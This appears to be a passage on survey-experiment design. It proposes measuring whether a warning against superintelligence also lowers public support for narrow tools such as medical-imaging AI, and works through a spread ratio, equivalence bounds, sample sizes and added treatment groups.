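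Spread could be measured by dividing the drop in support for other AI by the drop in support for superintelligence. Suppose the superintelligence warning lowered support for superintelligence by 0.40 standard deviations and support for AI that helps read scans by 0.04. The spread would be 10%. If the general warning lowered them by 0.30 and 0.15, the spread would be 50%, and the defenders would have good evidence that naming a narrow target helps. If both warnings gave a ratio near 50%, the skeptics would be right that people hear only "AI".

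To show that the taboo stays narrow, the researchers should decide beforehand how large a drop in support for medical AI would matter, perhaps 0.1 standard deviations. They should conclude that the spread is negligible only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the true effect were zero, they would need about 2,100 people per group for an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion. If 30% dropped out before a follow-up survey a month later, they would have to start with 3,000 per group, or 9,000 in all.

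A fourth group could read the superintelligence warning plus a sentence saying that AI tools for doctors are safe and worth having. Campaigners could then learn whether the reassurance protects trust in medical AI and whether it weakens the warning. Some participants in every group could also receive a new message each week for several months, and others could see the warning attributed to a Democrat or a Republican. These additions would require more participants, but the study would better reflect how a taboo would form.
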